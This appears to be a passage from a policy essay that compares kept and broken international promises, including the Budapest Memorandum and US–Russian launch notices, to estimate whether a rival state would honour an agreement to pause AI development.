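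The Budapest Memorandum did not specify how the other signatories would respond if one of them broke its promise. They had to seek action from the UN Security Council if someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, but Russia could veto it. For other disputes, they promised only to consult. American negotiators had insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to fight.

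Russia seized Crimea in 2014. The American and British foreign ministers met their Ukrainian counterpart in Paris that March. Russia's foreign minister was also in the city but did not join them. Vladimir Putin suggested that the revolution in Kyiv had created a new state with which Russia had signed no agreements. Five days before the full-scale invasion in 2022, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine had asked for consultations three times without success and would now ask a fourth time.

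The United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Russia in 2014 and sent Ukraine large amounts of weapons after the 2022 invasion. The Budapest Memorandum specified neither response, so the two governments had to work out what to do during each crisis. A fixed list of sanctions might have helped deter Moscow, but it is hard to know how much. Washington may not have agreed to a stronger text, given how carefully it avoided a military commitment.

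Ukraine also gave up something it could not get back in return for promises that others could break at any time. A would make a similar mistake if it destroyed its chips in exchange for B's promise. A halt that begins with reversible steps would let A restart its data centres if B cheated, though A might have lost some of its lead by then.

### What the kept promises had in common

The Incidents at Sea Agreement belongs beside the launch notices as a promise that rivals mostly kept.

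| Promise | Cost of keeping it when tested | Clear trigger? | Visible breach? | Could the other side answer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea rules | Very low | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the next encounter | Mostly kept |
| US–Russian launch notices | Low | Yes | Yes, by satellite | Yes, by stopping its own notices | Apparently still kept in 2026 |
| Military alliances | Often a war | Often disputed | Usually | Weakly, if it is already under attack | About half to three-quarters kept |
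| Russia's duty to explain its troops, 2022 | Exposing an invasion plan | Partly | Yes | Only with meetings | Broken |
| Russia's promise in the Budapest Memorandum | Giving up Crimea, and later the invasion | Yes | Yes | Not with anything agreed in advance | Broken |

Visibility alone did little good, even though satellites had photographed the Russian build-up for months and dozens of governments had discussed it in Vienna. The memorandum plainly prohibited the use of force, but clear terms were not enough either, as in the dispute over the Iran snapback.

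How much a state gives up by complying best distinguishes the promises that were kept from those that were broken. Russia continued to send launch notices while it was fighting a war in breach of its promises to Ukraine, so its government's general honesty cannot explain the difference. The notices also protect Russia, because they make the United States less likely to mistake a test for an attack. The other side's ability to respond to a breach matters too, as the Hague Code suggests, but its effect is harder to isolate because Ukraine was much weaker than Russia and also had territory that Russia wanted.

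Five cases cannot prove which factor matters most, especially since the promises that were easy to keep were also the ones the other side could answer in kind. The alliances show that states sometimes keep their promises even when thousands of their soldiers die as a result. But an ally often has its own reasons to fight, since an enemy that defeats its partner may attack it next.

### How much of this applies to an AI pause

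A's promise to halt looks more like the promises Russia broke than the ones it kept. To comply, A would have to give up a fast-growing lead. A breach would be harder to detect than tanks at a border, and B might find out too late to respond effectively. By contrast, a country that receives no notice of a test launch has lost little, and it can protest and withhold its own next notice.

A promise to pause may be easier to keep than a promise not to invade. A government that wants to conquer its neighbour gains nothing from promising not to, whereas A might fear its own AI systems. If A's leaders were frightened enough to see no gain in cheating, the pause would be about as easy to keep as a promise to give notice of launches. B therefore can't derive a single probability that A will comply from the historical record, because how much A gives up by complying depends on what A believes at the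 time.

If B still wanted a starting estimate, Chiba and colleagues' figure of two-thirds would be more suitable than the nearly perfect record of launch notices, because an alliance, like a halt, can demand a large sacrifice. B would then plan for about a one-in-three chance that A kept training, and should adjust that figure as it learned how much A feared a disaster and how easily A could hide a breach. Because A might need to break its promise only once, B would be badly exposed without a plan for a breach, even if its estimate were fairly accurate.

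Launches are frequent, so Washington and Moscow can regularly see whether the other still sends its notices, but a takeoff may come only once. A and B could still collect some evidence of their own from the yearly drill in which companies cut off their AI agents. The drill would help B judge whether A was able to stop. It would be much weaker evidence of whether A was willing to, because A would lose only a few hours in a drill, compared with six months in the middle of a takeoff.

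American and Soviet negotiators had been discussing launch notices as part of START, but in May 1988 they decided to put them in a separate agreement, so the notices could legally continue when New START lapsed 38 years later. A and B could likewise protect an easier part of their agreement, the incident line, by signing it as a separate treaty that would survive if one of them left the agreement on a halt.

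A separate treaty would do less to protect a report that could trigger the halt, such as a report that AI now does more than half of the research. For such a report, B should rely on the panel's own tests.
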